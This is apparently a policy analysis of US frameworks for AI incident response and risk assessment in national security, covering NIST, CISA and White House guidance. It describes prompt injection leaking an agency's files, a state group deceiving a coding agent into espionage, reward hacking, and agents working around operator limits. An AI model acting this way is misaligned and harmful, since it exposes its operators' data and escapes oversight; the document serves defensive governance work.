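# AI incident response and risk assessment frameworks for national security

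## Incident response and risk assessment in cybersecurity, and what AI changes

Incident response is the organised work of preparing for, detecting, containing, recovering from and learning from harmful events in computer systems. Risk assessment, which mostly comes earlier, is the work of identifying what could go wrong with a system and judging how likely and how harmful it would be. The US government has published guidance on incident response since 1991, mostly with intruders, malicious software and stolen passwords in mind.

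As armed forces, intelligence agencies and operators of critical infrastructure adopt artificial intelligence, officials and researchers have proposed extending incident response and risk assessment to AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system is attacked, is misused, fails harmfully or acts outside its instructions. Most of these proposals are American, and most build on existing documents. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, as quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), likewise calls for adding AI to "existing incident response doctrine".

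### The agencies and the term "super intelligence"

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, writes the guidelines that federal agencies use to secure their computers. Many private organisations follow them voluntarily. NIST also houses a centre for AI, which began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. According to NIST (2026), the centre facilitates testing and collaborative research on commercial AI systems. By October 2026 its acronym had changed again, to CAISSI.

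Two other agencies do the operational work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and infrastructure companies defend their networks and respond to breaches. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive systems.

CAISI gained its extra letter around the time the federal government changed its term for AI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order directing agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents but not existing rules, contracts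 or grants. SI means whatever US law already defines as AI, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. That definition is broad enough that it can include a spam filter. The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress, but the order left the existing legal definitions in place for the time being, as Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?*.

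NIST had retitled its AI topic page by the day after the order. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December. Outside this official usage, "superintelligence" typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts call the official term more aspirational than accurate. A federal document about an "SI incident" is therefore about an AI incident, and the phrase does not indicate how capable the system was.

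### What US law counts as an incident

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 defines an incident, in title 44, section 3552 of the U.S. Code, as an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises, without lawful authority, the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. An occurrence is also an incident if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, a security policy, a security procedure or an acceptable use policy.

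Confidentiality, integrity and availability are the standard triad of computer security, and the statute gives each a meaning:

- Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on who may see information, which covers both personal privacy and trade secrets. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour, breaches confidentiality.
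- Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and includes its authenticity. Someone who slips false examples into a model's training data attacks integrity.
- Availability means timely and reliable access. Flooding a model with requests until legitimate users get no answer is an attack on availability.

The statutory definition does not require an attacker, so an employee who emails a secret file to the wrong address has caused an incident. NIST's current response guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), adopts this definition, but its seven examples all begin with an attacker's action, such as sending phishing emails, deploying ransomware or compromising a vendor's software.

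The law also marks off a category of computer to which much of this guidance does not automatically apply. Under the U.S. Code, a national security system is an information system that an agency, or a contractor or other organisation acting for it, uses or operates for any of these purposes:

- intelligence activities;
- cryptologic activities related to national security;
- command and control of military forces;
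- equipment that is an integral part of a weapon;
- work critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions.

A system also counts as a national security system if procedures for classified information protect it at all times. Routine administrative applications such as payroll, logistics and personnel management do not count as mission-critical, but a payroll system that those procedures always protected would still qualify. Because the definition depends on how a system is used and handled, the same commercial language model could be part of a national security system when it sorts intercepted messages but not when it drafts leave forms.

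The Department of Homeland Security administers information security across the civilian agencies, but Congress excepted national security systems from that role. NIST's standards and guidelines apply to those systems only if the officials with policy authority over them expressly approve. Agencies that run such systems must still share information about incidents with the federal incident centre, but only to the extent consistent with the applicable standards and guidelines. A change to a NIST guide may therefore not apply to the systems where an AI failure would matter most to national security unless the officials who govern those systems adopt it separately.

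### The response cycle

NIST first published its guide to incident response, Special Publication 800-61, in 2004. Most practitioners learned revision 2, from August 2012, which divides the work into four phases. These phases are easiest to follow through an ordinary case, such as the theft of an administrator's password.

1. Preparation. Before anything happens, the agency appoints a response team, switches on logging and makes backups.
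2. Detection and analysis. An alert shows the administrator logging in from an unexpected country. Analysts work out whether the alert is genuine and what the intruder has reached.
3. Containment, eradication and recovery. The team disables the account to stop the damage spreading, removes whatever the intruder installed, and restores the affected machines from clean backups.
4. Post-incident activity. The team reviews what went wrong, and its conclusions feed back into preparation.

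Revision 3 replaced this circle in April 2025. Nelson and colleagues explain that in 2012 incidents were relatively rare and narrow, and response and recovery usually took a day or two. A separate team could handle each incident and review it afterwards. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months, which is too long to wait before sharing lessons.

Revision 3 arranges everything under the six "Functions" of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general scheme for managing cyber risk that many organisations already use. Govern covers strategy and policy, Identify means understanding current risks, and Protect means putting safeguards in place. These three make up the old preparation phase, but revision 3 treats them as continuing risk management that supports response without being part of it. Detect replaces detection and analysis, while Respond and Recover together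 cover containment, eradication and recovery. The old post-incident phase is now Improvement, a category within Identify that collects lessons from all six Functions at any time, including during an incident.

| Revision 2 (2012) | Revision 3 (2025) |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Detect, with Improvement |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond and Recover, with Improvement |
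| Post-incident activity | Improvement |

Revision 3 no longer gives detailed response steps, because Nelson and colleagues judged that they vary too much, and change too often, for a single static document. It mostly lists desired outcomes, assigns each a priority for incident response, and attaches recommendations to some of them. For actual steps it refers readers to playbooks, which are written procedures for particular kinds of incident, and names CISA's as examples. This should make the guide easy to extend to AI, because an author can attach an AI recommendation to an existing outcome. But the extension may contain very little that a responder could follow during an incident.

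Some of the existing recommendations also work well for AI. A response policy should specify which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and an organisation's leaders may need to make that decision for critical services. Where an outside provider runs part of the system, the contract should define each party's responsibilities and whether the provider may switch off a service on its own initiative. An agency that rents a model from a company depends heavily on these terms, since it may have neither the model's weights nor the complete logs. Revision 3 also recommends that people making decisions during an incident consider risks other than cybersecurity, including AI.

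### Risk as likelihood and impact

The companion procedure is NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (Special Publication 800-30), last revised in 2012. It treats risk as typically a function of the harm an event would do and the likelihood that it will occur. The assessor first sets the purpose, scope and assumptions, then identifies possible threat sources, the events they could cause and the weaknesses that would let those events do damage. The assessor then rates likelihood and impact, reports the result to decision-makers and keeps the assessment up to date.

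The ratings run from very low to very high, with scores of 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10. Two hypothetical events show how the ratings combine. In one, an administrator accidentally deletes live records about three times a year, and the agency cannot perform one of its main functions until it restores them. In the other, the agency expects a failure less than once in ten years, but the failure would almost certainly have several catastrophic effects on the country.

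| | Deleted records | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| How often it occurs | Moderate (5) | Very low (0) |
| Likelihood that it then does harm | High (8) | Very high (10) |
| Overall likelihood | Moderate (5) | Low (2) |
| Impact | High (8) | Very high (10) |
| Risk | Moderate (5) | Moderate (5) |

The assessor reads the overall likelihood and the final risk from lookup tables. Multiplying the scores instead would give 5 × 8 = 40 out of 100 for the deleted records and 2 × 10 = 20 for the catastrophe, which are moderate and low on NIST's 100-point scale. The tables put the catastrophe one band higher, at moderate, the same rating as the clerical mistake that deleted the records.

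That result is uncomfortable for anyone worried about rare and very large failures, which are the focus of many of the national security proposals. NIST offers the tables as a starting point that organisations can adapt, and suggests further questions for separating risks with similar scores, such as whether a risk would set off others and so deserves a higher priority. NIST also cautions that assessments are often imprecise, and that the likelihood score is based on evidence, experience and judgement rather than a statistical model. There may be little experience to draw on for a new kind of AI system. Assessments also go out of date as systems and threats change, and a vendor can replace the model underneath a system without any action by the agency.

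The risk guide covers more sources of trouble than the response guide, which Nelson and colleagues restrict to adverse cybersecurity events. The risk guide includes adversaries, accidents by users, natural disasters and "structural" failures, such as software running in conditions beyond its expected operating parameters. An assessor can therefore already record a malfunctioning AI system as a risk.

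NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary document from January 2023, covers harm from AI systems even when nobody has compromised them, for instance because they are unreliable, unsafe, biased or impossible to explain. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* counts harm to individuals and to the nation only where it arises from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The AI framework organises the work into four functions: govern, map (establish the context and what could go wrong), measure and manage. It recommends that organisations have a working way to override or deactivate an AI system whose behaviour departs from its intended use, with named people responsible for it. However, it is not an incident procedure and has no equivalent of the four phases, so an organisation that follows it may still not know whom to contact when an incident occurs.

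### What changes when the system is an AI

In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incident management. According to the abstracts that NIST (2026) published, Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argued there that every phase of the response cycle needs rethinking when the target is a model, a training pipeline or an autonomous agent. Saul was still using the four phases of revision 2, which NIST had replaced a year earlier.

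Analysis is the first part of incident response that AI makes harder, because the system's behaviour varies between runs. Investigators of an ordinary software fault try to reproduce it, but a language model usually chooses each word partly by chance, so the same request can produce a harmful action once and a harmless one the next time. If a fault appears in one run out of 200, a team that replays the request 100 times still has about a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A clean replay is therefore weak evidence that no fault exists. Investigators need complete records of the original run, which they will have only if someone decided beforehand to keep them.

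Causes are also hard to trace. An engineer can read the code of a conventional program, but a large model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and engineers can seldom identify which ones caused a failure. The cause might be the training data, the instructions, a document the model read while working, or deliberate tampering. In slides for the workshop, Saul (2026) advised teams to write down in advance how a system degrades and where a compromise could hide behind "normal" behaviour. The advice is sensible, but it assumes that someone knows what behaviour is normal for a system whose users keep finding new uses for it.

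Eradication may not be possible for some weaknesses in language models. A vendor can close a security hole in a conventional program with a patch, but these weaknesses have no such remedy. The best known is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Developers can retrain the model, filter what it reads and restrict what it may do. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but none guarantees that the next one will fail. Restoring the model from backup, the usual way to recover, also restores the weakness. On NIST's scale, an exposed weakness with potentially severe effects and no identifiable remedy rates "very high" in severity, the top score, and it could keep that rating for as long as the system runs.

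Teams then have to rely more on containment. Saul recommended that they work out beforehand which parts of a system they can isolate without halting essential work, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be.

When an AI system causes harm without an intruder, it is unclear whether the response team has a mandate to act. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that finds technology for US intelligence agencies, divides AI failures into intentional ones, such as poisoned data and stolen models, and unintentional ones, such as unauthorised decisions, discrimination and data drift, in which real-world conditions come to differ from the model's training data. Its 2021 analysis of 169 AI incidents included cases with no attacker. For example, a model that ranks satellite images for human analysts might start to miss an adversary's vehicles after the adversary repaints them. The information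 would still be secret, unaltered and available, and nobody would have broken a policy. On a plain reading of the statute, this is not an incident, though the consequences could be worse than those of many intrusions. An agency could close part of this gap by writing performance limits into its own security policies, since violating those policies does count as an incident.

The hardest case is the AI agent, a model joined to software that lets it use tools and act towards a goal. In announcing its workshop, NIST said that AI systems are becoming "both targets and sources of risk". An agent can be a source of risk as an attacker's tool, but it can also take a harmful step that neither an attacker nor its operator asked for. The existing categories handle this second case badly. Under NIST's risk guide, assessors rate adversaries, defined as individuals, groups, organisations or states, by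 their capability, intent and targeting. They rate accidents and equipment failures only by the range of their effects. An agent that works around a restriction to finish its task does not fit the definition of an adversary, but an assessor who files it under equipment failure has nowhere to record that it can plan several steps and pick its targets.

The statutory phrase "without lawful authority" is also hard to apply to agents, because they usually act with credentials their operators gave them. If an agent uses a valid password to delete files that nobody wanted deleted, a lawyer could argue either that it had authority to use the account or that its authority ended with its instructions. The clause on policy violations is easier to apply, provided that the operator had written a policy the agent could violate. Credentials also matter for containment. Saul's first piece of advice was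 to catalogue every non-human identity a system uses, including its keys, service accounts and delegated permissions, because a team without this list cannot be sure it has cut the agent off.

By the time of the workshop, NIST had not decided where such agents fit. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, listed the roles that AI can play in an incident: a victim or target, a deceiver that writes better phishing messages or sets traps for intruders, and a force-multiplier that carries out an attack or helps to detect one. The deceiver and force-multiplier always serve an attacker or a defender, and the list does not include an agent acting on nobody's instructions. Nelson also asked which example incidents would justify new guidance, a question that became easier to answer after the 2026 breaches by AI developers' own agents became known.

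## The NIST and CISA definitions of an AI incident

In July 2025 the White House asked federal agencies to prepare for AI incidents without saying what an AI incident is. The reason it gave, in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), was that AI systems may fail and disrupt critical services or infrastructure, which could describe a malfunction as easily as an attack. The tasks mostly extend cybersecurity work that agencies already did:

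- NIST, including CAISI, was to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that standards, response frameworks and the equipment of response teams cover AI. The equipment includes "fly-away kits", the portable gear that a team takes to a victim's site.
- CISA's response playbooks for federal agencies were to take account of AI, and agencies were to revise their own playbooks to match. An agency's chief information security officer would have to consult its chief AI officer, its senior privacy official and CAISI.
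- The Department of Homeland Security was to set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which infrastructure sectors would exchange warnings about threats to AI. It was also to write guidance for private companies on AI-specific vulnerabilities.
- The Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, were to encourage the sharing of information about weaknesses in AI systems.

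None of these tasks came with a deadline. The duty to consult is the most specific of them, and it assumes that the security officer is in charge and the AI specialists advise. That should work for an intrusion, because the security team will probably see the alert first. When a model starts giving bad advice, its users or the chief AI officer are more likely to notice, but the plan does not require them to call the security team.

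CNAS (2025), a Washington national security think tank, urged the government to involve AI companies in revising the playbooks and to include them in the new sharing centre. Agencies that rent models from these companies may need the companies' logs in any case.

### CISA's playbook for sharing information

CISA had already defined an AI incident in the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025 by its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with technology companies and other governments. This playbook covers what companies and CISA tell each other about an incident. It is separate from the response playbooks that the White House wanted revised, which set out how federal civilian agencies handle incidents.

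Raunak and Cihon, who opened NIST's May 2026 workshop, quoted the definition of an AI cybersecurity incident from CISA's playbook. Much of it repeats the statute's test of jeopardy to confidentiality, integrity or availability, but the list of things in jeopardy is new. It includes the AI system, the information on it, and any other system "enabled and/or created by the AI system".

That phrase is useful when, for example, an attacker corrupts the model that controls the pumps at a waterworks, because the pumps then count too. But "created" has no obvious limit. AI models now write a great deal of software, so on a literal reading a break-in at any website with model-written code would be an AI cybersecurity incident, even if the flaw was an ordinary one and the site no longer used AI.

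CISA also left out the statute's clause on violations of law and policy, which is the easier clause to apply when an AI agent misuses valid credentials. An agency could therefore have an incident under federal law that is not an AI cybersecurity incident under CISA's playbook.

The playbook grew out of two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented incident. CISA held them in June and September 2024, and the second simulated an incident in financial services. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, companies, federal agencies and international partners took part. CISA wanted to learn what an AI incident requires beyond a conventional one, including what information to share and how government and companies should work with each other. Such exercises can reveal that two organisations don't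 know whom to call, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a company would share embarrassing details in a real incident.

Sharing under the playbook is voluntary. CISA invites companies to report malicious activity and trends they notice before an incident occurs. After an incident, companies can use a checklist to report what happened, which AI systems it affected, the technical traces the attacker left and the steps taken to limit the damage. They can mark the material to show how widely CISA may circulate it.

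Companies have reason to fear that a candid account will be used against them by litigants or regulators. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields them from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules, exempts what they give the government from freedom-of-information requests, and restricts how regulators can use it. In return, companies must remove personal information that they know has no direct bearing on the threat.

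The Act protects only the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures. An indicator is, roughly, information needed to describe or identify a threat to a computer system or its data, such as a way of defeating a security control. Details of how someone poisoned a model's training data would probably qualify, but a report that a user had asked a chatbot for help with a pathogen probably would not, because no computer was under threat. The Act also excludes conduct that only violates a consumer product's terms of service, and such a violation may be all that an AI company can see when it first notices a misuser.

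Even this protection may not last. Congress let the Act lapse in October 2025 and has since extended it only for short periods. A stopgap measure preserves the liability protections until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Business groups want to attach a ten-year renewal to the annual defence bill, but the standoff in Congress has lasted more than a year (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes it to Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee and insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech. A draft federal AI bill from June would also extend the Act through fiscal 2035 (GovTech, 2026, *Proposed Federal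 AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*). If the protections lapse again, companies can still fill in CISA's checklist, but their lawyers will have good reason to advise against it.

### NIST's two categories

At the May workshop, Raunak and Cihon proposed dividing AI incidents by the AI's role. In an AI cybersecurity incident, which NIST defines as CISA does, an adversary compromises the AI. In an AI-induced incident, the AI's development, use or malfunction causes harm.

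| | AI cybersecurity incident | AI-induced incident |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Prompt injection; model theft; poisoned training data; extraction of private training data; compromised suppliers or infrastructure | Misuse, such as help with a bioweapon or a state's hacking campaign; malfunction, such as false answers or failures in critical infrastructure |
| Threshold | Actual or imminent jeopardy to confidentiality, integrity or availability | Harm has occurred |
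| Planned work | Update existing cybersecurity response practices | Write recommendations on misuse and malfunction |

NIST's list of malfunctions also includes reward hacking, in which a model scores well on its stated goal in a way its designers did not intend, and sycophancy, in which a chatbot goes along with a user's delusions or encourages self-harm.

The thresholds for attacks and AI-induced incidents are inconsistent. An attack counts as soon as it imminently threatens a system, but an AI-induced incident counts only once harm has happened. Suppose a company notices that a user is getting useful help towards a bioweapon and closes the account before anyone is harmed. NIST gives this kind of assistance as an example of an AI-induced incident, but the working definition does not cover this case because no harm has occurred. A national security agency would probably be eager to know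 about such a near-miss.

"Harm" on its own is also very broad, and could include a chatbot giving someone the wrong train time. Raunak and Cihon suggested that NIST could limit the definition to certain harms, such as those affecting national security and public safety, and they emphasize these harms in their plan for the second workstream.

The Information Technology Laboratory, the part of NIST that writes its cybersecurity guidance, shares both workstreams with CAISI. Special Publication 800-61 is an obvious starting point for updating practices for attacks on AI, but the work on misuse and malfunction has no equivalent document to amend. Raunak and Cihon also left open whether practices for attacks on AI need updating, asking whether existing guidance is sufficient and whether the resulting incidents are any different. NIST covered AI agents in a panel discussion on who is responsible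 for what, rather than as a separate category.

NIST has made slow progress on the main guide since then. On 2 November 2026, it published a report on the workshop, which had drawn more than 400 participants. The accompanying bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists the update to 800-61 as future work, along with new resources to help model developers prepare. The one change of wording is that the bulletin lists harm from "unintended actions" alongside misuse and malfunction, whereas the May categories did not mention it separately.

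*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), issued in October, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits, without direction from the operator or an adversary. On 9 November, NIST (2026) also released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, with a focus on agents, and invited comments until 18 December. The taxonomy should give responders common names for attacks, but it does not define when an attack becomes an incident.

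### Four hard cases

A definition matters most where people could reasonably disagree about whether something is an AI incident. These four cases are all plausible, and at least two have happened.

| Case | AI cybersecurity incident? | AI-induced incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions make an agent leak data | Yes | Only if nobody planted them as an attack |
| A thief copies a model and later uses it to do harm | The theft is | The later harm probably is |
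| A state runs an espionage campaign through ordinary AI accounts | Only if tricking the model counts as compromising it | Yes |
| Criminals use an AI tool against a victim that has no AI | No | Yes, on a literal reading |

Suppose an agent that handles an agency's email reads a message containing hidden text and forwards a folder of contracts to a stranger. This case seems easy to classify, since NIST names prompt injection as an example of an attack on AI. The contracts are no longer confidential, and an adversary caused the leak, which also means it is not a control incident under the October practices.

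At first, though, responders see only that an agent has sent files to an unfamiliar address. The cause could be a planted instruction, a dishonest employee's request, or the agent's misreading of a harmless line such as "please circulate to all suppliers". If the agent misread the line, there is no attacker, and the same leak is a malfunction. The category therefore depends on the cause, which may take days to find and may be impossible to determine from the logs. Meanwhile, the team has to cut off the agent's access whichever category applies. A guide with separate instructions for attacks and malfunctions would therefore need a common opening stage that covers at least containment and the preservation of evidence.

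Suppose a thief copies a model's weights, which is a breach of confidentiality at the developer, then trains the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and uses it six months later to attack a hospital. NIST describes AI-induced incidents as harm "aside from compromise of security properties". On a strict reading, that excludes the hospital attack, even though it looks like misuse, because it would not have happened without such a compromise. The attack would instead be grouped with the original theft and fall under cybersecurity guidance that is mainly about restoring the victim's systems. But the developer's systems may have been back to normal for months, and nobody can recall the stolen copy.

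It is sensible to treat these as two incidents with different victims. They still need to be connected, because the developer's knowledge of what the model can do might help the hospital and the authorities. Distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one, can also blur the line between theft and misuse. NIST classifies it as misuse when a threat actor uses it to make an uncensored model, although the developer may well consider it theft.

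In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for espionage against about thirty organisations, and that AI had carried out 80–90% of the operation. The group had told the model that it was doing defensive security testing. NIST's list of misuse includes a nearly identical case, in which a state actor uses multiple accounts with an AI provider to run offensive cyber operations.

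For the targets, the attack was an ordinary cybersecurity incident, and the existing guide applies. Whether it was also one for Anthropic depends on whether a model's refusal to help attackers is a security property. If it is, the deception compromised the model's integrity, and Anthropic should fix the weakness that let the trick work. Otherwise, the model was working as built, and the response is to close accounts, warn the targets and inform the authorities. Anthropic would presumably want to do all of these things whichever label applies. The label also doesn't determine whether legal protection applies. Techniques used against the targets' networks can be cyber threat indicators under the 2015 Act even though NIST calls the event misuse, but misuse of a model to design a weapon would probably fall outside the Act.

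The last case has become urgent. On 30 November 2026 CISA issued an alert about "agentic offensive frameworks", tools that use AI agents to automate stages of an intrusion. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents involving these tools at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reports that CISA would not say how many federal agencies were affected. The alert came during a run of breaches at the departments of Defense, Treasury and Justice, among others, though Greig does not trace each one to these tools.

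A victim with no AI system can have an AI-induced incident, because an attacker's use of AI helped cause the harm, but not an AI cybersecurity incident as CISA defines it. If the attacker's use of AI is enough to make an incident AI-induced, that category could soon include much of ordinary cybercrime, and responders would learn little from the label. In May, Nelson asked what guidance would suit an incident in which only the attacker uses AI, and noted that the current response guide does not assume defenders have adopted AI.

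CISA's alert mostly recommends doing familiar things faster. It found that the frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks, but not the techniques attackers use or the vulnerabilities they target. It told organisations to keep patching and restricting access, to watch for bursts of activity and disabled security tools, to rehearse playbooks for these incidents, and to name people who may carry out containment steps that managers have already approved and tested. Advance approval matters because attackers can move quickly. Greig reports that Canadian officials handled incidents in which attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in under three hours. An organisation that has to hold a meeting before disconnecting a server could lose most of that time.

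There is still a case for recording that an attacker used AI. Without a record, nobody can measure how common these attacks are or whether they are faster than others. The record may also give responders another way to stop an attack, because a company that hosts the model behind the attacker's tool can cut off access. This option isn't available when attackers run the model on their own machines. A field on the incident form would capture the use of AI without making AI-assisted attacks a separate type of incident.

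### Sharing, reporting and response

Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, have already drafted such a form for attacks on AI. Their taxonomy of 26 questions covers who is reporting, when the incident happened, the AI system, the incident itself and its consequences. A reporter would record the model's version, the origins of its data, weights and code, the suspected root cause, the attacker's access, the safeguards that failed, and whether the same incident could affect other AI systems. The form also has a field for links to related incidents, which would be a simple way to connect a stolen model with the harm it does later.

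Bieringer and colleagues' definition is stricter than CISA's because the event must not only affect confidentiality, integrity or availability but also lead to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Theft of a model would usually qualify, since the list of rights includes intellectual property. The exposure of an intelligence agency's secrets is harder to fit under the definition, as national security is not on the list. The definition is also looser than CISA's in one respect, because the effect on the system can be potential. Bieringer and colleagues wanted to include weaknesses that testers find before any attacker does, but it is hard to see how a successful test "leads to" any of the listed harms. They accept that they may need a tighter wording.

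The draft suggests treating Anthropic's model as a victim in the espionage case. It counts tampering with a model's input to change its output as an attack on integrity, which could describe the false story about defensive testing. But it excludes offensive AI, so the tools in CISA's alert would need another form. The draft also does not yet cover systems made of several models, which is a serious limitation now that many agents direct other agents.

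Twelve industry experts suggested what the form should include, and three of the researchers tried it on incidents from existing databases. This is a reasonable way to find missing questions, but it doesn't show that a security team could answer 26 of them while handling an incident. Bieringer and colleagues call the list an ideal rather than a minimum. The details others would need to reproduce an attack may also include the model's weights, which the company has good reason to keep secret. CISA's playbook has the same conflict. Bieringer and colleagues suggest leaving such details out or using a trusted third party.

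How much detail to ask for depends on what the information is for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop advanced AI, separated three activities in its workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026):

| | Purpose | When | Who tells whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Learning and prevention | Continuously | Developers, researchers and governments tell each other |
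| Incident reporting | Official awareness and oversight | After an incident, by a deadline | Usually a company tells an authority |
| Incident response | Containment and repair | As soon as someone identifies the incident | Internal teams and affected parties work together |

Some of the trouble with the federal definitions comes from using the same wording for different purposes. CISA wrote its definition for voluntary sharing, where breadth does little damage because CISA can ignore irrelevant warnings. NIST then adopted the wording as a starting point for response guidance, where a team needs to recognise an incident before it knows the cause. A legal duty to report needs an even narrower definition, because a company that guesses wrong may break the law.

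The Forum warned against sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger reporting duties. If an informal tip to CISA could start a legal deadline for reporting, companies would have another reason to keep quiet. The Forum also warned against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. It has an interest in longer deadlines because it speaks for companies that would have to meet them, but the case of the leaking agent gives its position some support. A company that has to file within hours may not know whether it is describing an attack or a malfunction. One solution would be a brief first notice that leaves the cause blank, followed by a fuller account.

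It also warned that reporting mandates do not substitute for the capacity to respond. An attacker who can gain privileged access in under three hours, as in the Canadian incidents, may have finished before the first notice reaches an official, and only people already watching the network can interfere.

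## Risk assessment of AI in intelligence and defence agencies

Some problems that slow incident response, such as missing logs and unclear contracts, are easier to fix before an agency starts using an AI system. American intelligence and defence agencies have had two main public guides for assessing AI in advance. A White House framework from October 2024 covered whether a use of AI was acceptable, and a Pentagon guide covers whether the computer system around the AI is secure. President Trump almost certainly withdrew the White House framework in June 2026, and no replacement appears to be public. The framework still matters because it is the most detailed public account of how an intelligence agency might decide whether to use AI for a task.

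### The October 2024 framework

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) accompanied National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), President Biden's policy on AI in national security. It covered AI that agencies built or bought for national security systems, but only the functions that depended on AI. If an agency used a model to search an image archive, for example, it would have had to assess the search function but not the whole archive. A separate Pentagon directive covered autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

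Agencies had to review each existing or planned use and assign it to a category, so the same language model could be prohibited for one task and almost unregulated for another.

| Category | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Tracking people solely because they exercise constitutional rights; removing human control over actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons | The agency may not use AI this way |
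| High-impact | Labelling someone a suspected terrorist to inform decisions about their liberty; using AI as the only means of producing finished intelligence | Minimum practices apply |
| Affecting federal personnel | Hiring, promotion, medical diagnosis | Minimum practices apply, with extra safeguards such as notice and appeal |
| Everything else | Summarising routine correspondence | Minimum practices are encouraged |

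Some prohibitions were conditional. For example, agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike if they had tested it rigorously and the estimates were overseen by trained people.

The high-impact category had a general test as well as a list of examples. A use qualified if the AI's output was "a principal basis" for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, rights, safety or several other interests. For these uses, the main requirements were:

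- The agency had to write a risk and impact assessment covering the purpose, the expected benefits, the ways the AI might fail and the quality of its data. The assessment was supposed to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency was not to use the AI.
- The agency had to test the system in a realistic setting. Where practicable, a reviewer who had not helped to develop it also had to evaluate it.
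- Operators needed training in the system's limits and likely failures, and the agency had to guard against their relying on it too much.
- The agency had to make clear who was accountable for decisions based on the AI, and how staff could refer a difficult case to senior leaders.
- After deployment, the agency had to keep monitoring and testing the system, and people had to review periodically whether its risks and benefits had changed.

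Each agency also needed a chief AI officer and a governance board with members from fields such as cybersecurity, privacy and law. Once a year, the agency had to send the president's national security adviser an inventory of its high-impact AI uses.

The chief AI officer could waive any minimum practice for a particular system for up to a year, and renew the waiver. To grant a waiver, the officer had to determine in writing that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, seriously impede critical operations, or cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer could not delegate this power, and had to report each waiver to the department head and the national security adviser within three days. Departments had to publish the number of waivers each year, but not the reasons for them.

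The framework contained much less guidance on what to do after a failure. The White House listed documenting "AI misuse, AI incidents, and lessons learned" among the tasks that agencies should consider giving their oversight officials, but it did not define an AI incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

### The 2026 memorandums

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The memorandum does not name the framework, but "associated guidance" probably includes it, because Biden's officials wrote the framework to carry out a section of NSM-25. If so, the minimum practices, which agencies had 180 days to adopt, were binding for little more than a year.

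The memorandum gave the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, and the White House budget office until 3 September to issue a new policy on AI in national security systems. The policy does not appear to be public as of early December. Officials may have missed the deadline or restricted the policy's circulation. The White House also ordered a classified annex, so outsiders may never see all of the rules.

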